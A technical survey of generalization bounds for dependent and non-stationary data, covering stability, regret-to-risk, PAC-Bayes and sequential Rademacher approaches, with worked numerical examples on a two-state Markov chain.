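An algorithm is stable with coefficient γ if removing any one observation from its training sample changes the loss of the resulting predictor by at most γ at every point. Replacing an observation then changes the loss by at most 2γ, because it amounts to removing one observation and adding another.

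For independent data, stability alone gives a guarantee. Let $\hat f$ be the loss function of the predictor that the algorithm returns, and let $\Phi = R(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)$. Exchanging $Z_t$ with a fresh observation leaves the joint distribution unchanged and changes the loss by at most 2γ, so the mean of Φ is at most 2γ. Replacing one observation changes the risk by at most 2γ and the empirical risk by at most $2\gamma + M/n$. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

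$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R_n(\hat f) + 2\gamma + (4n\gamma + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Many regularized algorithms have γ of order $1/n$, so the margin is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even when the class has infinite dimension.

Dependence invalidates the exchange, because the neighbours of $Z_t$ stay in the sample and still depend on its old value. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, therefore discard $b$ observations on each side of $Z_t$ and the last $b$ before the test point. Stability limits how much discarding these observations changes the predictor, and Yu's lemma then lets them treat $Z_t$ and the test point as independent of the remaining sample. A larger $b$ removes more dependence but changes the predictor more.

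Their φ-mixing bound concerns the expected loss on the very next observation, given the sample. Call it $R_{\text{next}}$. For any $b$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $|R_{\text{next}}(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)|$ is at most

$$(6b+2)\gamma + 6M\varphi(b) + \Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^n \varphi(k)\Big)\Big( 2(b+2)n\gamma + 2Mn\varphi(b) + M \Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With $b = 0$ and no dependence, this bound reduces to the i.i.d. bound for errors in both directions. If γ is of order $1/n$ and φ(k) decays like $k^{-r}$ with $r > 1$, the best $b$ grows like $n^{1/(r+1)}$ and the margin shrinks like $n^{-(r-1)/(2r+2)}$. Under geometric mixing, the margin is of order $\ln n/\sqrt n$.

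### Why β-mixing adds a separate term

In the φ-mixing bound, the factor $1 + 2\sum\varphi(k)$ limits how much one observation can change a conditional expectation, regardless of the past. The β coefficients average over pasts, so they do not provide this limit. The proof under β-mixing therefore uses independent blocks, and Yu's lemma adds a mixing term to the failure probability.

Splitting the sample into equal halves doesn't work here. Removing half of the observations could change the loss by $n\gamma/2$, which does not shrink when γ is of order $1/n$. Mohri and Rostamizadeh instead separate long blocks of length $a$ by short gaps of length $b$, so that $n = (a+b)\mu$. They bound the loss in the gaps by $M$ and apply McDiarmid's inequality to the long blocks. For a test point independent of the sample, this argument gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

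$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R_n(\hat f) + 2a\gamma + \mu b\Big(\frac Mn + 2\gamma\Big) + (4a\mu\gamma + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - (\mu-1)\beta(b) .$$

The theorem in the preprint, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), differs in two ways. Its exponent uses $n$ independent arguments, although there are only μ blocks, which makes the square-root term too large by a factor of $\sqrt{n/\mu}$. It also bounds the mean of |Φ| by a multiple of γ. This bound fails for an algorithm whose output does not depend on the data, since then γ = 0 but |Φ| has a positive mean. The mean of Φ does satisfy the bound, which is enough for the one-sided guarantee above.

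The first difference affects the rate. For β(k) ≤ $k^{-r}$ and γ of order $1/n$, the preprint obtains a margin of order $n^{-(r-1)/(4r+4)}$ and requires $r > 1$. With the sharper exponent and a fixed δ, the margin shrinks like $n^{-r/(3r+2)}$ for every $r > 0$. At $r = 4$ the two rates are $n^{-0.15}$ and $n^{-0.29}$. Even under very fast mixing, the second rate only approaches $n^{-1/3}$, because the bound assumes the worst-case loss for the observations in the gaps.

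### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector $h$. (Here λ is a regularization weight, not the parameter of the two-state chain.) Suppose that $K(x,x) \le \kappa^2$ and that the loss changes at most σ times as fast as the prediction. Because of the penalty, changing one observation moves the weight vector by at most $\sigma\kappa/(\lambda n)$. This moves every prediction by at most κ times as much, so

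$$\gamma \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda n} .$$

For labels between 0 and $B$, Mohri and Rostamizadeh use σ = $2B$, which is correct if predictions also lie between 0 and $B$. But the penalty only guarantees predictions within $\kappa B/\sqrt\lambda$ of 0, so in general σ = $2B(1 + \kappa/\sqrt\lambda)$. For $B = \kappa = \lambda = 1$, this raises the bound on γ from $4/n$ to $16/n$. The largest possible loss is then 4.

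The table gives the resulting margins at δ = 0.05 for observations with φ(k) = β(k) = ½ · 0.9^k, as in the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.05. The second row uses the same φ-mixing argument for an independent test point, where changing one observation changes Φ by only $4\gamma + M/n$, with no factor of $b$.

| Setting | n = 100,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | 0.29 | 0.009 |
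| φ-mixing, independent test point | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| φ-mixing, next observation | 110 | 6.3 |
| β-mixing, independent test point | 11 | 1.3 |

At 100,000 observations, none of the dependent bounds improves on the loss of at most 0.25 that comes from always predicting 1/2. The bound is especially large for predicting the next observation because the mixing time affects it through both $b$ and the sum of the φ coefficients.

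### From regret to risk

An online algorithm chooses a parameter vector $w_t$ from the first $t-1$ observations, suffers the loss $\ell(w_t, Z_t)$, and then updates. Its regret against a fixed $w^*$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_n = \sum_{t=1}^n \big( \ell(w_t, Z_t) - \ell(w^*, Z_t) \big) .$$

Many algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt n$ on any sequence. If the data are independent, $Z_t$ is independent of $w_t$, so the expected loss of $w_t$ on $Z_t$ given the past is its risk $R(w_t)$. If the loss is also convex in $w$, the average $\bar w$ of all the $w_t$ has risk no larger than their average risk. The expected excess risk of $\bar w$ is therefore at most $\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_n]/n$.

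When the data are dependent, $Z_t$ is generally not independent of $w_t$. Agarwal and Duchi (2012), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, therefore evaluate $w_t$ on $Z_{t+\tau-1}$, which comes τ steps after the last observation that influenced $w_t$. If losses lie between 0 and $M$ and are $G$-Lipschitz in $w$, the expected difference in loss between $w_t$ and $w^*$ on this delayed observation is within $2M\beta(\tau)$ of $R(w_t) - R(w^*)$.

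Regret, however, counts the loss of $w_{t+\tau-1}$ on that observation, not the loss of $w_t$. If the algorithm moves by at most $\kappa_t$ at step $t$, with $\kappa_t$ never increasing, the two losses differ by at most $(\tau-1)G\kappa_t$. Adding up, with a correction for the ends of the sequence, gives

$$\mathbb E[R(\bar w)] - R(w^*) \le \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_n]}{n} + 2M\beta(\tau) + \frac{\tau-1}{n}\Big( 2M + G\sum_{t=1}^n \kappa_t \Big)$$

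for every τ. The algorithm itself doesn't use τ, so it can run without any knowledge of the mixing rate. The process only has to converge to a stationary distribution, and β can be the weaker coefficient that looks at one future observation.

The condition on $\kappa_t$ is necessary. Let $Z_t$ be +1 or −1, redrawn by a fair coin toss with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise equal to $Z_{t-1}$, and let the loss be $wZ_t$ with $w$ between −1 and 1. Every fixed $w$ has risk 0. An algorithm that plays $w_t = -Z_{t-1}$ has an average loss of about $-(1-p)$ over $n$ steps, while the best fixed $w$ has an average loss of about $-1/\sqrt n$. The algorithm's regret is therefore very negative, even though each $w_t$ it plays has risk 0. It exploits the dependence by jumping between −1 and 1 whenever the sign changes.

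To get high-probability guarantees, Agarwal and Duchi split the sum into τ interleaved sequences and apply a martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality to each. This adds a term of order $M\sqrt{\tau\ln(\tau/\delta)/n}$. Under φ-mixing, $\varphi(\tau)$ replaces $\beta(\tau)$. Under β-mixing, applying Markov's inequality makes the mixing term a multiple of $M\beta(\tau)/\delta$, as in the blocked bound that allows mismatches.

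Standard gradient methods have $\kappa_t$ of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the movement term is of order $\tau/\sqrt n$. If mixing is geometric, taking $\tau$ proportional to $\ln n$ gives a rate of $\ln n/\sqrt n$. If the mixing coefficients instead decay like $k^{-r}$, balancing $\tau/\sqrt n$ against $\tau^{-r}$ gives a rate of $n^{-r/(2r+2)}$ for the expected excess risk, or $n^{-0.4}$ at $r = 4$.

Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as a parabola, allow faster rates. For these losses, $\kappa_t$ is of order $1/t$ and regret is of order $\ln n$, so the expected excess risk is of order $\beta(\tau) + \tau\ln n/n$. That gives $(\ln n)^2/n$ under geometric mixing and, up to logarithms, $n^{-r/(r+1)}$ under algebraic mixing. Agarwal and Duchi also prove a fast rate that holds with high probability under φ-mixing, using the fact that the losses of $w_t$ and $w^*$ barely differ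 once $w_t$ is close to $w^*$.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomized predictors. A randomized predictor is a probability distribution $Q$ over the class, from which we draw a new predictor for each prediction. Its risk $R(Q)$ and empirical risk $\hat R_n(Q)$ are averages over $Q$. Before seeing the data, we fix a reference distribution $P$, called the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

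$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\Big[ \ln \frac{Q(f)}{P(f)} \Big]$$

measures how far $Q$ has moved from it, and replaces the complexity of the class.

For 0–1 losses and independent data, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big( \hat R_n(Q) \,\|\, R(Q) \big) \le \frac1n \Big( \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta} \Big),$$

where kl(q‖p) is the divergence between coin tosses with probabilities $q$ and $p$. Since kl(q‖p) ≥ $2(q-p)^2$, the margin is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. It improves to order $1/n$ when the empirical risk is 0, because kl(0‖p) ≥ $p$.

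The proof starts with one predictor $f$, for which the expectation of $\exp(n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_n(f)\|R(f)))$ is at most $n+1$. The average of this exponential over $P$ also has expectation at most $n+1$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $(n+1)/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Jensen's inequality then extends the bound from $P$ to any $Q$, adding a $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ term. Because the average does not involve $Q$, the bound holds for every $Q$ on the same event of probability at least $1-\delta$.

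### Graph colouring

In *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009), Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel extend this theorem to dependent data by colouring a graph. Each observation is a vertex, and an edge joins any two that depend on each other. If no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, each colour marks a set of independent observations. (The paper's definition of an edge only ensures that such observations are independent in pairs, but the proof needs them to be jointly independent.)

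The bound is the i.i.d. bound with $n$ replaced by $n/\chi^*$, where $\chi^*$ is the fractional chromatic number, the smallest number of colours needed when a vertex may be divided between several colours. In learning to rank, for example, 100 items form 9,900 ordered pairs, but pairs that share an item are dependent, so the pairs count as only 50 observations.

A mixing process usually has some dependence between every pair of observations. All vertices then need different colours, and $n$ observations count as one. Ralaivola and colleagues therefore colour the independent blocks $\tilde U_1, \dots, \tilde U_\mu$ instead. The first observations of all the blocks share one colour, the second observations another, and so on. This takes $a$ colours for $a\mu$ observations, so the sample counts as μ. Yu's lemma returns to the real data, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $Q$ satisfies

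$$\mathrm{kl}\big( \hat R_n(Q) \,\|\, R(Q) \big) \le \frac1\mu \Big( \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2(\mu+1)}{\delta - 2(\mu-1)\beta(a)} \Big) .$$

For the two-state chain from the table, with $n$ = 100,000, $a$ = 100, μ = 500, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 10, the margin is 0.14 if the empirical risk is 1/2 and 0.04 if it is 0. The smaller margin is below the 0.063 that the blocked Hoeffding bound gives for a single fixed predictor.

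### The delayed game

In *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024) derive a PAC-Bayes bound using an online game with $n$ rounds and a delay of $d$ steps. The game is used only in the proof and does not have to be run.

1. In round $t$, an imaginary player chooses a distribution $P_t$ over predictors, using only $Z_1, \dots, Z_{t-d}$.
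2. Each predictor $f$ receives the cost $c_t(f) = f(Z_t) - R(f)$.
3. The player pays the average cost under $P_t$, written $\langle P_t, c_t\rangle$.
4. The player then learns $Z_{t-d+1}$, if that observation exists.

The player may know the true risks, since the game exists only in the proof. Let $Q$ be the output of the real learning algorithm. By the definition of the costs, its generalization error is minus its average cost in the game. Adding and subtracting the player's costs gives

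$$R(Q) - \hat R_n(Q) = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \langle P_t - Q,\, c_t\rangle - \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \langle P_t,\, c_t\rangle .$$

The first sum is the player's regret against $Q$. The second doesn't involve $Q$, so the proof doesn't need a uniform bound over a class of functions.

The delay $d$ controls the second part. Assume that, conditional on any past up to time $t-d$, the expected loss of every predictor at time $t$ is at most $\varphi_d$ below its risk. Each term $-\langle P_t, c_t\rangle$ then has a conditional mean of at most $\varphi_d$. For losses between 0 and 1, splitting the rounds into $d$ interleaved sequences shows that the second part is at most $\varphi_d + \sqrt{2d\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

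To bound the regret, the player runs $d$ copies of an ordinary online algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. With exponential weights, which multiply a predictor's prior weight by $e^{-\eta c}$ after a cost $c$, each copy has regret at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\eta + \eta n/(2d)$. Altogether, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q) \le \hat R_n(Q) + \frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\eta n} + \frac\eta2 + \varphi_d + \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

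The parameter η must be fixed in advance, but a union bound over a grid of values allows a nearly optimal choice. At the optimal value, the two terms containing η sum to $\sqrt{2d\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/n}$. Under geometric mixing, $d$ is proportional to $\ln n$. If $\varphi_d$ decays like $d^{-r}$, the margin is of order $n^{-r/(2r+1)}$, or $n^{-0.44}$ at $r = 4$. For the two-state chain and a KL divergence of 10, $d = 31$ gives a margin of 0.14 regardless of the empirical risk. Abélès and colleagues acknowledge that the bound of Ralaivola and colleagues can be better when the training error is small.

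They also describe their assumption as weaker than β-mixing. It is weaker in one respect, because it only concerns the losses. If a persistent disturbance changes every loss by at most 0.01, $\varphi_d$ is at most 0.01, however large β is. But the assumption must hold after every past, as under φ-mixing, and the Gaussian autoregression violates it for a loss that is 1 when the value is negative. Agarwal and Duchi address this with Markov's inequality, which replaces $\varphi_d$ with $\beta(d)/\delta_2$ and adds $\delta_2$ to the failure probability.

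Delays can also improve Agarwal and Duchi's result. If the algorithm itself runs τ copies in rotation, the movement term disappears and the condition on $\kappa_t$ is no longer needed. But the user then has to choose τ, which requires some idea of the mixing rate.

### Learning from observed cycles

For regenerative processes, Banerjee and Alquier also derive a PAC-Bayes bound from their cycle inequality. The quantities $L$, $H$, $T$ and $N$ again summarize the observed cycles, and $b(u)$ is the unknown contribution of cycles longer than the cutoff $u$ to the mean cycle length. Write $\hat R_{\text{cyc}}$ for the average loss over completed cycles. For a fixed $s \le 1/(2u)$, a slightly simplified form of their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

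$$R(Q) \le \hat R_{\text{cyc}}(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{sL} + \frac{sH + 2u + N\,b(u) + T}{L} .$$

Only the first two terms depend on $Q$, and we can compute both from the data. The best $Q$ multiplies the prior weight of each predictor by $e^{-s\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its total loss over the completed cycles. We can also select $s$ from a grid using an observable criterion. Suppose long cycles are exponentially rare and the prior gives probability at least $c\varepsilon^D$ to the predictors within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for some constants $c$ and $D$. Then the expected excess risk is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, and we can run the algorithm without knowing any of these constants. A numerical guarantee still requires a bound on $b(u)$.

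For the two-state chain with a divergence of 10, the bound gives a margin of about 0.11 at $u = 200$ and $s = 0.0025$. The theorem in its original form gives 0.08 at $s = 0.0033$. (The earlier figure of 0.13 for one predictor includes the cost of choosing $s$ after seeing the data.)

### How the guarantees compare

The table shows how the required sample size grows with the mixing time $t$ at a fixed accuracy, ignoring logarithms. It assumes geometric mixing and, for the stability bounds, γ of order $1/n$.

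| Bound | Growth of required sample | What we must know to compute it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, φ-mixing, next observation | $t^4$ | γ and φ(k) | the algorithm's output |
| Stability, β-mixing | $t$ | γ and β(k) | the algorithm's output |
| Regret to risk, convex loss | $t^2$ | $\kappa_t$ and β(k) or φ(k) | the averaged predictor |
| PAC-Bayes with blocks | $t$ | β(a) | every $Q$ |
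| PAC-Bayes with delay | $t$ | $\varphi_d$ | every $Q$ |
| PAC-Bayes with cycles | mean squared cycle length over mean length | cycle boundaries and a bound on $b(u)$ | every $Q$ |

A Rademacher bound covers every predictor, but a bound that covers every $Q$ may not. A single predictor $f$ corresponds to a $Q$ concentrated on $f$, whose divergence from the prior $P$ is $\ln(1/P(f))$. For a finite class with a uniform prior, this is the logarithm of the number of predictors, as in the finite-class bound. But if the prior is continuous, such as a Gaussian distribution over weights, each predictor has prior probability 0 and the divergence is infinite. The guarantee then applies only to predictors with some randomness in their weights.

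## Forecasting, changing distributions and bounds without mixing

Most of the bounds so far control the risk $R(f)$, the expected loss on an observation that comes from the stationary distribution and is independent of the sample. A forecaster cares about a later observation of the same series, given what has already happened. For a forecast $s$ steps ahead, the expected loss is

$$R_{n+s\mid n}(f) = \mathbb E\big[ f(Z_{n+s}) \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n \big] .$$

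The stability bound for the next observation covered the case $s = 1$. Zimin and Lampert (2015), in *Conditional Risk Minimization*, call the risk in this case the conditional risk and $R(f)$ the marginal risk. They argue that the conditional risk should lead to better predictors, because a dependent sample contains information about future observations.

### How far apart the two risks can be

In the two-state chain with switching probability 0.01, so that λ = 0.98, the predictor that always predicts 0 has marginal risk 1/2. If the last label was 0, its conditional risk $s$ steps ahead is $(1-\lambda^s)/2$, which is 0.01 for $s = 1$, 0.32 for $s = 50$ and 0.49 for $s = 200$.

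The best predictor can also differ between the two risks. "Always 0" and "always 1" have the same marginal risk, but the one that matches the last label has a much lower risk for the next step. If predictors can use the last label as an input, "repeat the last label" minimizes both risks. More generally, a rule that is best for every input minimizes both, as long as the input contains everything in the past that helps to predict the target. The choice of risk matters when the class contains no such rule or the input leaves out part of the relevant past.

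The two risks get closer as the forecast looks further ahead. Kuznetsov and Mohri note that for a stationary process they differ by at most $M\varphi(s)$, whatever the past. The two-state chain attains this bound, because φ(s) = ½λ^s. Under β-mixing, the largest difference over the class is at most $M\beta(s)$ on average over pasts, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $M\beta(s)/\eta$ with probability at most η. For the Gaussian autoregression with θ = 0.9, where φ(s) = 1 at every gap, the difference at $s = 100$ is therefore at most $0.0009M$ with probability at least 99%.

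A bound on the marginal risk therefore becomes a forecasting guarantee if there is a long enough gap between the training data and the target. But the gap works by making the recent past uninformative about the target. For the chain, it raises the conditional risk of the better constant rule from 0.01 to nearly 1/2.

### When the distribution changes

If the process is not stationary, the marginal risk $R_t(f) = \mathbb E[f(Z_t)]$ depends on time, and even a perfect estimate of past risks can be wrong about the future. Kuznetsov and Mohri measure the change by the discrepancy

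$$d(t, n+s) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \big| R_t(f) - R_{n+s}(f) \big| .$$

Their bound for non-stationary β-mixing processes adds this quantity to the blocked Rademacher bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R_{n+s}(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + 2\,\bar{\mathfrak R}_\mu(\mathcal F) + \Delta + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a) .$$

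Here Δ is the average discrepancy over the odd blocks or over the even blocks, whichever is larger, and β(a) is the largest mixing coefficient over all starting times. Because the observations no longer share one distribution, the complexity $\bar{\mathfrak R}_\mu$ is an average over positions within a block, again taking the larger of the odd-block and even-block values.

(The published confidence term is half as large. Its proof lets one block change the average over its half of the sample by $M/(2\mu)$, but each half has only μ blocks, so the change can be $M/\mu$. For one predictor with independent fair-coin losses and δ = 0.0001, the smaller term fails about eight times as often as it should.)

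The discrepancy compares risks instead of distributions, so it is unaffected by changes in distribution that leave the risks of the class the same. For example, a process may keep its mean and covariances constant while the rest of its distribution changes. The expected squared loss of a linear forecast depends only on the mean and covariances, so the discrepancy between any two times is 0. If a Markov chain starts from a fixed state, there is some discrepancy at first, but it soon fades. For the two constant rules on a two-state chain with λ = 0.99 that starts in state 0, the average discrepancy over 10,000 steps is about 0.005.

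Steady drift is harder to handle. Suppose the observations are independent but the risks can change by up to γ per step. Training on the last $m$ observations then adds a discrepancy of order γm, and for a fixed VC class the estimation error is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The sum of these two terms is smallest when $m$ is of order $\gamma^{-2/3}$, which gives an error of order $\gamma^{1/3}$. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound of the same order, which Barve and Long proved for classification in 1996. With γ = 0.001, the error is of order 0.1, and only about the last hundred observations help, however long the record is.

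The discrepancy is hard to estimate because it involves the risk at a time for which there are no data yet. In their paper on mixing processes, Kuznetsov and Mohri mention upper bounds on it that can be estimated under mild conditions. They cite methods that compare samples from two distributions, but a forecaster has no sample from the future. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) write that it is not known whether this discrepancy can be estimated, and they propose a different one.

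### Marginal risk without mixing

Kuznetsov and Mohri also prove that no algorithm can control the marginal risk for all stationary processes, even when the class contains a perfect predictor. Suppose the class can label two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in every possible way. The first observation is either $x_1$ with label 1 or $x_2$ with label $y_0$, each with probability 1/2, and every later observation repeats it. Half of the time the sample contains only $x_1$ and so gives no information about $y_0$.

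For any algorithm, we can choose $y_0$ to be the opposite of what the algorithm tends to predict at $x_2$ after such a sample. The algorithm's risk is then at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/8, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. Kuznetsov and Mohri conclude that mixing is necessary for learning in this sense. The theorem shows that the assumption cannot be dropped in general, but not that learning fails for every process that is not mixing. For example, labels that alternate from a random start never mix, but their average converges quickly.

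In this example, a sample that contains only $x_1$ with label 1 will continue in the same way, so any predictor that fits the sample has a conditional risk of 0.

### Bounding the conditional risk directly

For one predictor fixed in advance, part of the i.i.d. guarantee holds under any dependence at all. Given the past, the difference $R_{t\mid t-1}(f) - f(Z_t)$ has mean 0, so a martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

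$$\frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n R_{t\mid t-1}(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The margin is the same as for independent data, 0.012 in the first section's example. But the bound is on the average of the conditional risks along the observed path. That average may be far from the marginal risk or from the conditional risk of the next step, which is the one the forecaster wants.

The second discrepancy of Kuznetsov and Mohri measures the distance to the next step. It allows weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ on the observations:

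$$\mathrm{disc}(q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \Big( R_{n+1\mid n}(f) - \sum_{t=1}^n q_t\, R_{t\mid t-1}(f) \Big) .$$

The discrepancy can be large even for a stationary process. For the chain with switching probability 0.01, the conditional risk of a constant rule is either 0.01 or 0.99, and its average over a long sample is about 1/2. With equal weights, the discrepancy for the two constant rules is therefore about 0.49. If we instead weight only the steps that started from the current label, and weight them equally, the discrepancy is 0. Kuznetsov and Mohri use weights of this kind for a chain whose transition probabilities depend on the state.

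With these weights, slow mixing adds very little error. At $n$ = 10,000, about 5,000 steps start from the current label, and the estimate of the conditional risk has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. The standard deviation of the empirical risk around the marginal risk is 0.05, about 35 times as large. The estimator of Zimin and Lampert comes from nonparametric forecasting, which commonly gives more weight to past moments that resemble the present.

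The discrepancy also depends on the class of predictors. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a walk on a circle of $N$ points that moves one step back with probability $p$ and one step forward otherwise. If the predictors are weighted averages of the two neighbouring positions, the forecast error depends only on the direction of the step, so the discrepancy is 0 for any sample weights that add up to 1. If the predictors' two coefficients need not add up to 1, the error also depends on the position, and the discrepancy is generally not 0.

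According to Kuznetsov and Mohri, this discrepancy can be estimated from data under some additional assumptions. Some assumption about the next step is unavoidable, because nobody has observed it yet. For the chain, it is enough to assume that the transition probabilities do not change.

### Sequential Rademacher complexity

The martingale inequality covers one predictor, and a union bound extends it to a finite class. An infinite class needs a new form of symmetrization. The proof replaces the ghost sample with a tangent sequence, in which each $Z'_t$ has the same distribution as $Z_t$ given the real past but is drawn separately. Given that past, we can swap $Z_t$ and $Z'_t$ without changing their joint distribution, but swapping them also changes the past on which every later observation depends.

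Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, who introduced this approach in 2010, start from the last observation and work backwards, allowing the worst possible values at each step. This leads to the sequential Rademacher complexity,

$$\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F) = \sup_{\mathbf z}\, \mathbb E\Big[ \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \sigma_t\, f\big( z_t(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{t-1}) \big) \Big] .$$

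The supremum is over binary trees $\mathbf z$. Each random sign decides which branch to follow, so the choice of the $t$-th observation can depend on all the earlier signs. In ordinary Rademacher complexity, the observations do not depend on the signs. The theorem, which Kuznetsov and Mohri restate and extend to forecasts further ahead, says that for any process

$$\mathbb E \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \big( R_{t\mid t-1}(f) - f(Z_t) \big) \le 2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F) .$$

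Sequential complexity can be very large even for simple classes. A threshold rule outputs 1 if the input is at least θ and 0 otherwise, and the class of all such rules on the interval from 0 to 1 has VC dimension 1. Take a tree that carries out a binary search, starting at 1/2 and repeatedly halving the interval. It moves to the middle of the left half after a +1 and to the middle of the right half after a −1. For any sequence of signs, some threshold rule outputs 1 at every point with sign +1 and 0 at every point with sign −1. The sequential complexity is therefore 1/2 for every $n$, as large as for a class that can produce all patterns, and the bound is vacuous.

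This limitation is real because a process can follow the same tree. Let the labels be independent fair coin tosses, and let each input be the next point in a binary search determined by the earlier labels. Some threshold then fits the whole sample perfectly, although every threshold has a risk of 1/2 at every step. So no bound that depends only on the VC dimension can hold for all dependent sequences.

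For two-valued classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the greatest depth of a tree on which the class can match every sequence of signs. For thresholds on an interval it is infinite, but if the inputs are stored with 53 binary digits it is only 53, because a binary search over the 2^53 possible inputs ends after 53 steps.

Linear predictors don't have this problem. If weight vectors have length at most Λ and inputs have length at most $R_0$, the sequential complexity of the predictions is at most $\Lambda R_0/\sqrt n$, the same bound as for independent data. The calculation is also the same, because each new sign is independent of all earlier signs and of the input at that step. But going from predictions to losses is more expensive. Kuznetsov and Mohri use a contraction lemma with the extra factor

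$$8\big( 1 + 4\sqrt2\, \ln^{3/2}(en^2) \big),$$

which is about 3,900 at $n$ = 10,000. For independent data the corresponding factor is 1.

Their main theorem avoids the worst-case tree by drawing a random tree from the process itself. Let $\mathcal N$ be the covering number of the class on this tree at radius α, and write $\|q\|$ for the square root of $\sum_t q_t^2$, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for equal weights. For weights fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ satisfies

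$$R_{n+1\mid n}(f) \le \sum_{t=1}^n q_t f(Z_t) + \mathrm{disc}(q) + 2\alpha + M\|q\| \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\mathbb E[\mathcal N]}{\delta}} .$$

In their example, a two-state chain keeps its state with probability 2/3 and the class again consists of thresholds. On the values 0 and 1 these form only two different functions, so the expected covering number is 2, while for the worst tree it is at least $2^n$. (The weights that depend on the current label are not fixed in advance. Kuznetsov and Mohri cover such cases with a version that holds for all weights at once.)

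An earlier theorem in Kuznetsov and Mohri bounds the conditional risk under φ-mixing. Its margin contains the sequential complexity and a term of at least $\sqrt n\,\varphi(s)$, up to a factor that depends on δ. With λ = 0.98 and $n$ = 10,000, this term falls to 0.1 only for forecasts at least 308 steps ahead. By then the conditional and marginal risks differ by at most 0.001, so the theorem gives little information about the forecasts for which the distinction matters.

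### What ergodicity gives

Adams and Nobel proved in 2010 that for any stationary ergodic process and any class of finite VC dimension, the largest difference between empirical risk and risk tends to 0. The result gives no rate, and the notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* points out that the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. The proof shows that if uniform convergence failed, the class could label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, which contradicts its finite VC dimension.

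A companion paper by Adams and Nobel suggests a shorter explanation. It shows that VC classes have finite bracketing numbers. This means that for every ε there is a finite list of pairs $(l, u)$ with $\mathbb E[u(Z) - l(Z)] \le \varepsilon$ such that every $f$ in the class lies between the two functions of some pair. For such an $f$,

$$\hat R_n(f) - R(f) \le \hat R_n(u) - R(u) + \varepsilon ,$$

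and $l$ gives a similar bound in the other direction. The ergodic theorem makes the averages of the finitely many bracketing functions converge, so the whole class converges with them. But the ergodic theorem comes with no rate, and neither does this argument.

The result covers thresholds on an interval even though their sequential complexity never shrinks, because the binary search sequence that keeps it large is not stationary. The result does not contradict the earlier theorem that no method is consistent for all stationary ergodic processes. Consistency there means approaching the performance of the best of all predictors, whereas here we only compare predictors in one fixed VC class.

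Without a rate there is no PAC guarantee. As the first section showed, for any sample size, an ergodic label can switch so rarely that it almost always stays constant over the whole sample.

Some processes that are not β-mixing still have uniform convergence rates. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) considers Markov chains in which each step applies a random function that brings any two starting points closer together. The chain need not be irreducible or aperiodic. Under regularity conditions on the function class, the paper bounds the rate of uniform convergence using Rademacher complexity. The coin-driven autoregression is a chain of this kind and is not β-mixing.

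### Processes with several possible long-run averages

A stationary process that is not ergodic is a mixture of ergodic processes, and each realization follows only one of them. Shalizi and Kontorovich therefore measure risk within the component that generated the sample. Vladimir Pestov did this earlier for exchangeable sequences, whose distribution does not depend on the order of the observations. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable sequences are mixtures of i.i.d. sequences.

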